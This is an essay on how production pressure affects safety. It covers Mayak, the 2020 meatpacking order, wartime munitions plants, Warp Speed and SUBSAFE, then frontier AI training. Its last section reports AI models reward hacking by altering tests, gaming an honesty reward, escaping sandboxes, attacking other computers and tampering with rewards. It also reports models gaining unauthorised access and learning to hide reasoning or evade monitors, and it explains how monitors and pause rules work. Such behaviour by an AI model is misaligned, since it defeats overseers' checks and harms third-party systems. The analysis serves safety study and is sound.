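On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded. Its cooling system had failed, and faulty instruments gave the operators no adequate warning as the waste dried out and overheated. The explosion released about 740,000 terabecquerels of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but about a tenth drifted over an area where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved more than 10,000 of them over the next two years, often without telling them why. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, but the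 Soviet government didn't acknowledge it until 1989.

The explosion came nine years after the rush to build the first bomb, and poor maintenance and design contributed to it as much as the loss of the choice to stop. Secrecy made its effects worse because people who did not know about the contamination could not avoid it. Secrecy and military urgency alone do not explain the Soviet workers' radiation doses, because American plutonium workers at Hanford in Washington state also started work in secret under wartime orders, and their recorded doses were far lower. Soviet managers were willing to accept injuries that their American counterparts tried to prevent.

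### The meatpacking order of 2020

The coronavirus spread easily in meatpacking plants because workers stood close together for long shifts in cold rooms, doing heavy work that made it hard to keep a mask in place. By early April 2020 outbreaks had begun to close plants. On 27 April John Tyson, chairman of Tyson Foods, warned in full-page newspaper advertisements that the food supply chain was breaking. President Trump signed his order under the DPA the next day.

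He directed the Secretary of Agriculture to "take all appropriate action" to keep meat and poultry plants running, consistent with federal health guidance. He was mainly trying to overrule state officials. In the order, he complained that some states' actions had led to the complete closure of large plants and might conflict with the guidance. The companies mostly supported him. Ken and León (2022), in *Necropolitical Governance and State-Corporate Harms*, a sharply critical study of the pork industry, state that company heads and lobbyists had drafted the order.

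Workers at a Smithfield pork plant in Missouri also objected, and sued the company for the protective measures that federal guidance recommended, not for money. A judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, was better placed to ensure compliance. But Ken and León report that OSHA, short of inspectors, had announced on 13 April that it would try to handle coronavirus complaints informally, by having employers investigate themselves.

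*Immigrant workers in the meat industry during COVID-19* (Gottlieb, Jungwirth and colleagues, 2025) reports that by September 2020 OSHA's fines came to $29,000 for 1,500 infections and 12 deaths. That is about $19 per infection. The workers could still legally quit, but nearly half lived in low-income families, and some plants paid bonuses for not missing a shift.

### Infections near the plants

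*Livestock Plants and COVID-19 Transmission* (Taylor, Boulos and Almond, 2020) gives the most detailed estimate of the harm. It compares counties with and without large meat or poultry plants, using cases and deaths reported up to 21 July 2020. It adjusts for differences such as income, population density, household size, age, ethnicity, and the number of people in prisons and nursing homes. Some comparisons are only between counties in the same state.

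Counties with plants had an estimated 4 to 6 extra cases per 1,000 people, on top of a baseline of about 8, and 0.07 to 0.1 extra deaths per 1,000, on top of about 0.2. Multiplied by the population of those counties, these differences come to 236,000 to 310,000 extra cases and 4,300 to 5,200 extra deaths, or 6 to 8 per cent of all American cases and 3 to 4 per cent of all deaths at the time. Most of the extra cases were among people who did not work in the industry, as plant workers made up only an estimated 12 to 15 per cent of them.

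Taylor and colleagues tested in several ways whether the virus simply spread faster in the kinds of places where companies build meat plants. They matched each county with a plant to two similar counties without one, and the difference remained. They also used the value of livestock each county sold in 1959 to predict where plants would be today, since farming in 1959 can hardly have been a response to anything that affected the virus in 2020. The estimates from this method were mostly larger, though they could still mislead if old livestock counties differ from others in some further way that affects infection. When the researchers analysed the logarithm of the rates to give a few extreme counties less weight, the relationship was smaller but still positive.

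The results on closures bear more directly on the choice to stop. Plants closed for an average of nine days in 26 counties where cases had been growing unusually fast. Within a week of closure, growth fell back to its earlier rate, and after three or four weeks it was lower than in counties with no plant. Taylor and colleagues point out that an unusually fast outbreak tends to slow anyway, and that plants may have used the closure to introduce better precautions. To reduce the first problem, they compared these counties with others that had fast-growing outbreaks but no closures.

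A single plant in South Dakota shows the same pattern in more detail. In *COVID-19 Outbreak Among Employees at a Meat Processing Facility*, Steinberg, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) found that the plant averaged 67 new cases a day among its employees at the outbreak's peak, and about 10 a day within a week of closing. Cases began falling before the closure, and employees took fewer tests after it, so the closure does not account for the whole drop.

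Faster production lines were associated with more coronavirus infections. The Department of Agriculture granted some poultry plants waivers to process 175 birds a minute instead of 140. Of the 120 poultry plants in the study by Taylor and colleagues, 48 had a waiver, and 16 of those waivers dated from 2020. The rise in cases associated with a plant was about twice as large if the plant had a waiver, though this estimate was less precise. In DCReport's *USDA Study Shows Working Conditions in Meatpacking Plants Likely Drove Coronavirus Outbreaks*, a researcher named Krumel suggests this is because faster lines need workers to stand closer together. The companies had asked for the waivers, so this result concerns a government relaxing a limit rather than compelling production.

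Taylor and colleagues avoided claiming that the plants caused the extra cases, because neither an experiment nor an accident of policy had randomly determined which plants stayed open. Their evidence that plants spread the virus is still strong for an observational study, since it comes from several methods with different weaknesses. The count of extra cases does not measure the order's effect, because it includes infections from before the order and from plants that would have stayed open without it.

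### Whether the order caused the infections

A chronology drawn from Steinberg and colleagues and from Ken and León shows that much of the spread occurred before the president signed any order.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Officials learn of the first case at the South Dakota plant, which has 3,635 employees |
| 12 April | The plant begins to close, after 369 confirmed cases |
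| 25 April | 929 of its employees, more than a quarter, have caught the virus |
| 27 April | Federal officials have counted 4,913 infected meat and poultry workers in 19 states, and 20 deaths |
| 28 April | The president signs the order |
| 10 July | At least 162 meatpacking workers have died |
| 31 December | At least 67,018 meat workers have caught the virus |

The South Dakota plant had one of the country's worst outbreaks while no federal order was in force. But only about 7 per cent of the year's recorded infections among meat workers date from before the order. That share is an underestimate, because tests were scarce in April and the early count covered only 19 states. The dates alone therefore don't show whether the order increased infections.

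A better test is whether any plant received a binding instruction, and none did. Willett (2022), writing for a federal appeals court in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods*, found that the order "had no immediate legal effect". The order passed the president's DPA powers to the Secretary of Agriculture, who never used them on a meat company. His department wrote to companies that closed plants "should" reopen as soon as they could after adopting the health guidance, and that action under the DPA was under consideration if it became necessary. In March, the president had remarked that he hadn't needed the act because no company had said no.

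Several accounts therefore overstate the order. Taylor and colleagues write that it mandated that plants remain open. Ken and León write in one passage that it compelled them to, and in another that it did not explicitly do so. Workers who had fallen ill and families of workers who had died were suing Tyson in Texas. Tyson wanted to move the cases to federal court and claimed to have acted under federal direction, so the court examined that claim closely. Willett concluded that the government had encouraged Tyson but had not directed it.

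Another appeals court had already rejected a similar argument from Tyson in lawsuits from Iowa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tyson Loses Again in Appeals Court Challenge of Covid Liability* (2022). Willett's court, the Fifth Circuit (2022), then applied his reasoning to Swift Beef. These rulings decided which courts should hear the cases, not whether the companies were liable, but they suggest that a firm can't easily use the DPA's liability protection if it never received an order. State legislatures gave companies more reliable protection. By July 2020, Iowa and North Carolina had passed laws limiting companies' liability for coronavirus infections.

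An order with no legal force can still change what people do. Ken and León report that closures quickly became rarer after 1 May, while infections kept rising. State health officials may have hesitated to close a plant that the president had declared essential, and managers may have felt safer staying open. But some plants had finished cleaning by then, and others had put up barriers between workers, so closures might have fallen anyway. Nobody has yet separated these explanations.

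Comparisons with other countries suggest that large outbreaks could happen without an American-style order. Gottlieb and colleagues found high infection rates in German and Dutch meat plants, where workers had similarly insecure jobs. But those governments also treated meat as an essential industry, so their plants are not a clean example of production without government pressure.

### Whether meat was running short

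The president justified the order by arguing that a few closures could quickly affect the whole country. He wrote that closing one large beef plant could eliminate more than 10 million servings in a day, or about one for every 33 Americans. Taylor and colleagues support his argument with evidence of the industry's concentration, noting that 12 plants produce over half of the country's beef and another 12 produce over half of its pork. Closing one average-sized plant in either group would therefore remove about 4 per cent of the country's beef or pork production.

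*Meat Production and Supply Chain Under COVID-19 Scenario*, an industry review by Ijaz, Yar and colleagues (2021), reports that American beef and pork processing in the last week of April and the first week of May was about 40 per cent lower than a year earlier. Over eight weeks from 5 April, cattle slaughter fell by 22 per cent and pig slaughter by 13 per cent. Farmers with nowhere to send their animals killed millions of pigs and threw the meat away.

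It is less clear whether shoppers went short. Zimmerman, Siddiqui and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling Airborne Virus Threats in the Food Industry*, write that plant closures led to meat shortages early in the pandemic. But Ken and León write that shop managers and government analysts saw no significant shortage of pork, that the country exported about a third of its pork, and that Americans had plenty of other protein. Both accounts could be right if some shops ran out of some cuts for a few weeks. That would be a real disruption, especially for farmers, but much less serious than hunger.

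The drop was also brief. From June to August, beef production was close to its highest level before the closures, according to Ijaz and colleagues. The order may have worked, or plants may have reopened once they had cleaned up and enough workers had recovered. Because the closures lasted nine days on average, most closed plants would have reopened soon even without the order.

Plants could also run more safely than they did in April. In UC Davis' *Meatpacking Plants Increased COVID-19 Cases in US Counties*, the economist Tina Saitone explains that infection rates in counties with plants later matched those elsewhere, partly because plants had adopted measures to protect their workers. A short stop to install those measures might therefore have reduced the year's meat production only slightly. The strongest argument for the order concerned the next two weeks' supply, which was a better reason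 to install the measures quickly than to run without them.

### What compulsion adds to commercial pressure

Commercial pressure makes stopping more expensive. The owners of the metal mines that had more injuries when mineral prices rose could still have closed a dangerous shaft and lost the day's income. A binding order can make stopping an offence, or leave the decision to someone who doesn't see the danger.

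An order to keep producing often has no effect, because many firms would have kept running anyway. Suppose a company will stop only if it thinks the chance of a disaster that week is above 1 in 100. In a normal week the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the order changes nothing. But once every few years an inspector finds a crack that raises the chance to 1 in 20, and the company would stop if it could. Forcing it to run for that one week adds as much risk as nearly ten years of normal production.

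Injury rates will rarely show such an effect, because it is concentrated in a few unusual weeks. The effect also varies by firm. Brunner Mond did not want to purify TNT at Silvertown, so government pressure changed where the work took place. Tyson wanted to stay open, so the federal government had little to force on it. A competitive company with low-paid workers can run a dangerous plant without government pressure, and no federal order explains why about nine in ten of the 259 counties with large meat plants had no recorded closure.

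Even so, an order that a firm welcomes can make it less safe by weakening the people outside the firm who might have stopped production. A health department can normally close a company's plant even if the company objects. If the national government sides with the company, the department may lose the power to close the plant or be afraid to use it.

Orders to keep producing can include safety conditions. The meatpacking order tied continued production to health guidance, but the guidance was only advice. A government could make such conditions binding, pay for the extra staff and equipment, and let named people on site stop work without asking permission. Such an order might leave a plant safer than it was under market competition.

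The four cases are well known because people died, so they can't show how often compulsion causes harm. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the orders. For example, segregation affected who loaded ships at Port Chicago, and a police state ran Mayak.

These cases are better evidence that the mechanism exists. At Silvertown and Port Chicago, people who understood the work objected before the explosion, and the authorities overruled or ignored them. Neither inquiry found what set off the explosives, so it is unknown whether heeding the objections would have prevented the explosions. At Silvertown, moving the TNT away from houses would almost certainly have saved lives even if it had still exploded. Meatpacking has by far the best measurements of harm, but the government never compelled a plant to stay open. Compulsion was strongest in the Navy and at Mayak, but neither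 case has a comparable group of sites that were free to stop.

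## Accelerated programmes and what kept them safe

While untrained sailors were loading ammunition at Port Chicago, American explosives factories had one of the lowest injury rates in manufacturing. Several other programmes have handled dangerous things in a great hurry with little harm. They are the best evidence that urgent government demand need not worsen safety practice.

### American ordnance plants in the Second World War

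Time's *Accident or Villainy?* lists five explosions between 7 August and 23 September 1940, as American explosives production began to expand. They killed 65 people, 51 of them at one plant in Kenvil, New Jersey. Output grew from less than 11 million pounds of explosives in January 1941 to more than 250 million in January 1944, according to the wartime newspaper article *Army strives to take some of the risks out of warfare*.

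In *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943*, Kossoris (1944) compiled injury rates for the Bureau of Labor Statistics from more than 50,000 workplaces. The last column below is the product of his first two.

| Industry, 1943 | Disabling injuries per million hours | Share that killed or totally disabled the worker | Such injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 5.3 | 4.6% | 0.24 |
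| Ammunition, except for small arms | 19.0 | 0.6% | 0.11 |
| Shipbuilding | 31.5 | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| All manufacturing | 20.0 | 0.4% | 0.08 |

Explosives workers had about a quarter as many injuries per hour as the average factory worker, but about three times as many injuries that killed or totally disabled them. Kossoris took the low injury rate as proof that an extremely hazardous industry can protect its workers. The rate does show that the plants were good at preventing ordinary injuries, but it is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

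Injuries per hour fell by 28 per cent between 1942 and 1943 at 35 explosives plants that reported in both years, while the rate for manufacturing as a whole hardly changed. These factories did not depend on exhausting hours. Kossoris's totals for the explosives industry work out at about 45 hours a week per worker, far below the 60 or more common in British munitions works in 1916.

*Explosive Accident Summary* (Moran, 1992) measures the main danger more directly, by counting explosions and fires at American ammunition plants, arsenals, depots and proving grounds.

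| Year | Explosions and fires | Deaths | Deaths per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 1942 | 95 | 148 | 1.6 |
| 1943 | 223 | 88 | 0.4 |
| 1944 | 268 | 53 | 0.2 |
| 1945 | 73 | 10 | 0.1 |

Deaths fell by almost two-thirds between 1942 and 1944 even though incidents nearly tripled. Some of the rise in incidents may reflect better reporting of small fires, and Moran warns that the records may be incomplete. Eight explosions caused 43 per cent of the deaths, but 1942 would still have been deadlier than 1944 without its two worst explosions, which killed 71 people.

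### How the Army organised safety

The military had learned from earlier disasters. After lightning set off explosions at an ammunition depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey, in 1926, the military created the body that became the Defense Department's explosives safety board, according to the U.S. Army's *JMC Aggressively Employs Explosives Safety Measures*. The government built 60 new plants for the war on large tracts of land so engineers could space the production lines far apart. Contractors ran the plants under common safety rules. The Ordnance Department's *Ordnance safety manual* is dated 1 December 1941, six days before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

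The department's safety branch investigated explosions and published 135 summaries of their causes and how to prevent more. Two towers for melting explosives blew up within three months of each other at the Iowa Ordnance Plant, killing 35 people. The second explosion came during a shift change, when more people were nearby. Moran reports that engineers then re-examined melting towers across the system and made hundreds of changes.

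The safety branch also urged plants to keep workers away from the most dangerous steps. Pressing explosives into shape caused 44 recorded accidents but only 6 deaths. Moran cites such figures to explain why plants press explosives by remote control. Five accidents in melting units killed 46 people.

Bodeau, in *Military Energetic Materials*, reports that TNT poisoned at least 17,000 American workers in the First World War and killed more than 475. In 1938 the Ordnance Department and the Public Health Service began a joint health programme for the plants. Gaydos, in *Occupational Health in the U.S. Army, 1775–1990*, reports that 28 workers at government-owned plants died of occupational disease in the Second World War, over 968,000 worker-years. That was 5 deaths per billion pounds of explosives, compared with 230 in the First World War.

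Gaydos credits regular inspections and managers who enforced the inspectors' recommendations. Bodeau gives more weight to strict hygiene and to machines that took over much of the shell loading. He also observes that rapid wartime production has tended to expose workers to far more poison than peacetime production. Production in the second war was therefore much safer than in the first, but probably less safe than in peacetime.

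Plants limited the amount of explosive in each building so that an explosion in one would not set off the next. The safe distance between buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive, so a building that holds eight times as much has to stand twice as far from its neighbours. This safeguard failed at one contractor, the Triumph Explosives Company in Maryland, where managers let explosives build up to meet a production rate the site was not designed for. According to Moran, no one there realised that the gaps between buildings had become useless. In May 1943 an explosion spread to four buildings and killed 15 people.

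The good record was also limited to the factories. Moran counts more than 1,800 deaths in 12 explosions involving ships, including the one at Port Chicago. That is nearly six times the number killed in all the plants. He suggests that a crew unloading bombs at Bari, Italy, may have been hurrying because its contract paid per item lifted. Managers can space out a factory's buildings, but a ship's hold puts thousands of tons of explosives and the people handling them in one place.

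### Operation Warp Speed

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or longer. Researchers test a candidate in the laboratory and in animals, then in three phases of human trials. The first phase usually involves a few dozen people and mainly tests safety and dose. The second involves hundreds, and the third tens of thousands, some of whom receive a placebo. The company then builds up manufacturing and applies for a licence. Companies spend much of the ten years waiting, because they will not pay for the next step until the previous one has succeeded.

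Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, cut the waiting between stages of COVID-19 vaccine development. GAO found that some animal studies ran alongside human trials and that companies combined or overlapped trial phases. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still required a large placebo-controlled trial, and Moderna's enrolled about 30,000 people. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

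Suppose a vaccine trial takes eight months and making the first doses takes six. Doing both at once cuts the total from 14 months to eight without shortening the trial. If the early doses cost 300 million dollars and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, the expected waste is 150 million. That loss could ruin a company, but it is a small expense for a government facing thousands of deaths a week.

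The government carried most of this risk by paying several companies to make doses they might have to throw away. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government had promised to buy its vaccine if the FDA authorised it. These arrangements also helped protect the trials, because a company has less reason to explain away a worrying result if somebody else has already paid for the doses.

Vaccine developers used the power to pause trials several times. AstraZeneca halted its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill, and its American trial stayed closed for more than six weeks. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for eleven days in October. That month the FDA also published a requirement for a median of two months' safety data after the last dose, over White House objections. This made it practically impossible to authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November.

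A faster programme still has less time to discover rare or delayed harms. If a vaccine seriously injures one person in 100,000, a trial that gives it to 20,000 people has an 82 per cent chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore had to keep monitoring vaccines after authorising them. In April 2021 they paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days because six of the nearly seven million people who had received it developed a rare blood clot.

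Warp Speed involved some compulsion. Agencies required contractors to prioritize supplies for vaccine production, according to EPTA's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a European parliamentary network's summary of the GAO report. But this kind of order affects who gets supplies such as glass vials first, and no company had to continue a trial that worried its doctors.

### Emergent's Bayview plant

The same programme also produced a serious failure. In May 2020 Emergent BioSolutions won a $628 million federal contract, Good Morning America reported. Its Bayview plant in Baltimore made vaccine for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, and in March 2021 workers accidentally mixed AstraZeneca material into 15 million doses' worth of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Production then stopped for about three months, according to *Emergent's Covid vaccine problems more extensive than previously known*.

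Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated, and their majority staff found that the government had awarded Emergent the contract despite the company's history of serious deficiencies (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2022). Emergent's staff were inexperienced and many soon left, according to press reports collected in KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. FDAnews' *Emergent Hid Quality Problems With COVID-19 Vaccines, New Report Shows* reports that shortly before the FDA visited in February 2021, employees removed tags identifying quality problems in some batches.

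By May 2022 the investigators had counted about 390 million doses that Emergent had to destroy. In August the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million, for a total of 525 million. The plant had made these additional doses between August 2021 and February 2022, so stopping production for three months had not fixed its quality problems.

Democrats ran both committees and were criticising a contract awarded by a Republican administration. Emergent replied that regulators had visited its sites dozens of times, sometimes at its invitation. The number of ruined doses is harder to dispute than the committees' judgement of who was to blame.

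KFF Health News reports that no contaminated doses reached the public. Safety practice at Bayview was poor, but patients were protected because the FDA had not allowed the plant to release its vaccine. The waste still caused harm because many countries were desperately short of vaccine in early 2021.

### Reactors sold to commercial owners

Production pressure can also rise without a government programme. When American states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through the prices that officials set. The new owners earned money only by selling power, so they lost revenue every day a reactor was shut down. Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety.

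Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others and found that both safety and electricity generation had improved after the sales. An earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that sold reactors ran about 10 per cent better, mostly because they had fewer and shorter outages.

This is the opposite of what happened in the metal mines, where injuries increased when mineral prices rose. One explanation is that a mine can often keep digging after a miner breaks an arm, but a reactor that develops a fault may shut down automatically and stay shut for weeks. Hausman (2011) reported that supporters of the sales made a similar argument, because they expected the new owners to work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns. The buyers may also have been better managers, or companies with several reactors may have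 learned from each of them.

Regulators can also help keep plants safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. It did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. But production pressure can affect regulators too. In late 2001 the Commission let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run for six weeks past the date its staff had proposed for an inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

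Hausman measured fairly common events, and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979, so her study could not show directly whether a meltdown had become less likely. She also cautioned that reactors were ageing and that some might become unprofitable. An owner who expects to close a reactor soon has less reason to pay for maintenance whose benefits would come ten years later.

### Submarines after USS Thresher

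On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher, recently out of a shipyard overhaul, sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The usual explanation is that a pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks. During the overhaul, inspectors had tested 145 pipe joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard. The submarine had thousands of such joints, and testing the rest would have extended its time in the yard.

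The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, that December. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out or help a flooding submarine to surface. For each part, the builder must keep test results or measurements showing that it meets the specification, and an expert's opinion that it looks sound is not enough. Until the Navy has this evidence, it restricts how deep the submarine can dive.

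SUBSAFE also divides authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved. A third group audits the work. If a weld fails inspection a week before launch, the manager can pay for a faster approved repair or accept a delay, but he can't approve the weld himself. The Navy treats a part as unsafe until somebody shows that it is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. After the Columbia accident, investigators cited the programme as a model for NASA.

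The Navy kept a demanding schedule, commissioning 41 ballistic missile submarines between 1959 and 1967. From 1915 to 1963 it had lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had postponed Scorpion's safety work to get her back to sea sooner and had not certified her. Investigators still disagree about why she sank, so the postponed work may not have been the cause.

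Part of the improvement must come from better submarines, because many of the earlier losses involved crude designs. Even so, at the old rate the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now.

SUBSAFE has not caught everything. For about 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, and audits relied on the false results. The fraud affected about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. No submarine sank as a result, probably because the hulls had strength to spare.

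### The protective conditions

In the safe programmes, someone who was not responsible for output could stop the work. The FDA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Navy's technical authority all had this power. The ordnance plants are a partial exception because the department that wanted the shells also employed the safety inspectors, but the Public Health Service provided an outside check. Emergent also had a powerful regulator in the FDA, which kept the company's bad doses from patients. But the FDA knew too little about what was happening inside the plant to prevent the waste.

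This condition also limits how much the safe cases prove. They show that people can work fast, for a government or under heavy commercial pressure, without much loss of safety. But they provide little evidence about what happens when a government removes the choice to stop, because in most of them people could still stop. Vaccine companies, for example, paused trials, and reactor owners shut down for repairs.

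Crews in the ordnance plants were large enough and well enough trained to keep hours moderate. Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production* describes how the government sent military personnel to some vaccine makers that were short of quality-control staff. Emergent did not have enough experienced people and could not get them quickly with money alone.

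Money for parallel work let people save time without skipping tests. It paid for vaccine doses before the trials ended, and for enough land to keep explosives buildings apart. But Emergent also had plenty of federal money. A plant that is paid to produce more before it has enough people to check the product can simply produce more waste.

Honest reporting made the other protections work. With the Army's accident summaries, an explosion in Iowa could lead to changes at other plants. At Emergent, employees removed the evidence that an inspector would have needed. The managers at Triumph may not have hidden anything, but the result was similar because nobody tracked how much explosive had built up.

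Most of the safe programmes also faced a well-understood hazard. Emergent did too, because drug makers have long known that a factory making two products can mix them up. Emergent had money, a familiar hazard and a regulator with real power, but lacked experienced crews and honest reporting. We can't tell from one plant which of those two gaps mattered more, but we can tell that the other three conditions are not enough to prevent a failure.

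### Good management or familiar hazards

The history of TNT can help separate the two explanations. At the start of the First World War, most people believed TNT was harmless to handle. British scientists then discovered that it passes through the skin, and British factories introduced showers and washable work clothes. Gaydos reports that American manufacturers did not, so American workers continued to be poisoned after the British had understood the danger. By the Second World War, the Army had both the knowledge and an organisation that acted on it.

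Torpex, a less familiar explosive, had a worse safety record. It was more powerful than TNT, and the Navy filled mines, torpedoes and bombs with it. It exploded twice at a depot in Hastings, Nebraska, in 1944, killing 18 people, and a similar accident at McAlester, Oklahoma, killed 11. Moran writes that the Navy stopped using Torpex after a number of such explosions. These accidents happened at naval depots rather than Army plants, so differences in management may also have contributed.

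The first two vaccines used a technology that no regulator had licensed before, but they were tested with an old method and proved safe. A placebo-controlled trial can reveal a common side effect even if nobody knows how the vaccine causes it. A new product is much less dangerous if people already have a reliable way to find its faults.

People usually learned these methods after a disaster. In 1955 the US government licensed the first polio vaccine within hours of the trial results being announced. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. The government then tightened its control of vaccine manufacture. Reactor operators reformed their training after Three Mile Island, and the Navy created SUBSAFE only after Thresher sank. Good management kept later programmes safe partly because managers could draw on lessons from earlier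 accidents.

The plutonium works at Hanford comes closest to an exception. Nobody had handled plutonium in quantity before the war, yet the workers' recorded radiation doses stayed far below those at Mayak. Hanford's doctors based their first plutonium limits on what had happened to the women who were poisoned by radium while painting luminous watch dials. The people living around Hanford fared worse. In its early years the plant released large amounts of radioactive iodine, which drifted over nearby farms and got into the milk.

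## How frontier AI training is run and where safety work needs it to stop

The doctors at Hanford could learn from what radium had done to the dial painters, but companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have few earlier accidents to learn from. They had several of their own in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their training after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. How a training run works determines what they needed the pause for.

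### From text to a finished model

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, computers run the model on trillions of words of text and check the probability it gave each word that actually followed. For each word, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If it gave the right word a 50 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave 1 per cent, the penalty is 4.6. The computers then adjust the model's numbers slightly to lower the penalty. By the end of pretraining, the model has picked up a lot of grammar, fact and reasoning, but it has been trained only to continue text.

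Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it based on its scores. Fortune (2026) describes this as learning by trial and error to maximise a reward. Developers build an "environment" for each kind of task, with instructions, software the model can use and a grader that scores the result.

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a faulty program, and the grader gives 1 point if the program passes its tests. Two attempts pass, so the average score is 0.25. A common training method subtracts that average from each score, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. It then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. But if one success came from altering the tests instead of fixing the program, it also counts as +0.75, so training makes this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, more likely.

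Many RL tasks now let a model work as an agent, running code and using other software for hours. An agent can do damage while the developer is still training it, so part of the hazard arises during production, before release.

The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the training run and tests some of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides what follows into three stages. Models first stay in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Employees then use them for practical work, and finally the company offers them to outsiders. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

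### Machines that already run day and night

Training computers run around the clock because idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, but they still stop often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Engineers restarted from the latest checkpoint each time, and the chips did useful work for more than 90 per cent of the period.

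A developer can therefore stop a run without ruining the model, but stopping delays training and leaves hardware idle. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about 67 million dollars, though a company can reduce the loss by using the chips for other work.

Computers can run around the clock, so an order to train without stopping would mainly affect the people who check the tasks, monitor the run, fix problems and decide whether to continue.

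### Checking the tasks

An RL environment may set an impossible task, use a grader that rewards a shortcut, or run software that connects to something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was building environments faster than its systems could check them for such faults. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults began to appear faster than the company fixed them.

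This backlog builds up like latent defects in a plant, and hiring more people to build tasks makes it grow faster unless the company also hires people to check the tasks.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Engineers changed the training environments and went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits.

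In April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month after finding, among other problems, that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Monitors read this reasoning to catch bad behaviour. If training rewards a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its actual reasoning.

During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software while the people responsible for the environments tested and repaired them. Staff flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before entering another run. Some faults still got through, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than necessary.

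Anthropic tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a few flawed tasks among thousands of sound ones, and Anthropic doubts that cheating in training was the only cause of that summer's incidents.

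### Watching the run

Staff also have to watch what a model does while it trains. Before July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored its employees' use of frontier models and its frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this left out some training and other work in which models used tools.

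OpenAI has since required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

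Like the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It also depends on people being willing to pause. Fortune describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's account of August, the teams have to start it.

Monitoring at OpenAI uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors, and monitoring can also take a great deal of staff time. If a system checks a million attempts a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, people have to examine 100 false alarms. At half an hour each, that is 50 hours of work a day, which requires at least three people on duty at all hours. A company short of staff would be tempted to make the detectors less sensitive.

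Anthropic built a detector that blocks an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic first used it in tests, then had to adapt it for RL environments because a model that loses reward whenever the detector catches it could learn to evade the detector instead of stopping the bad behaviour.

### Testing unfinished and finished models

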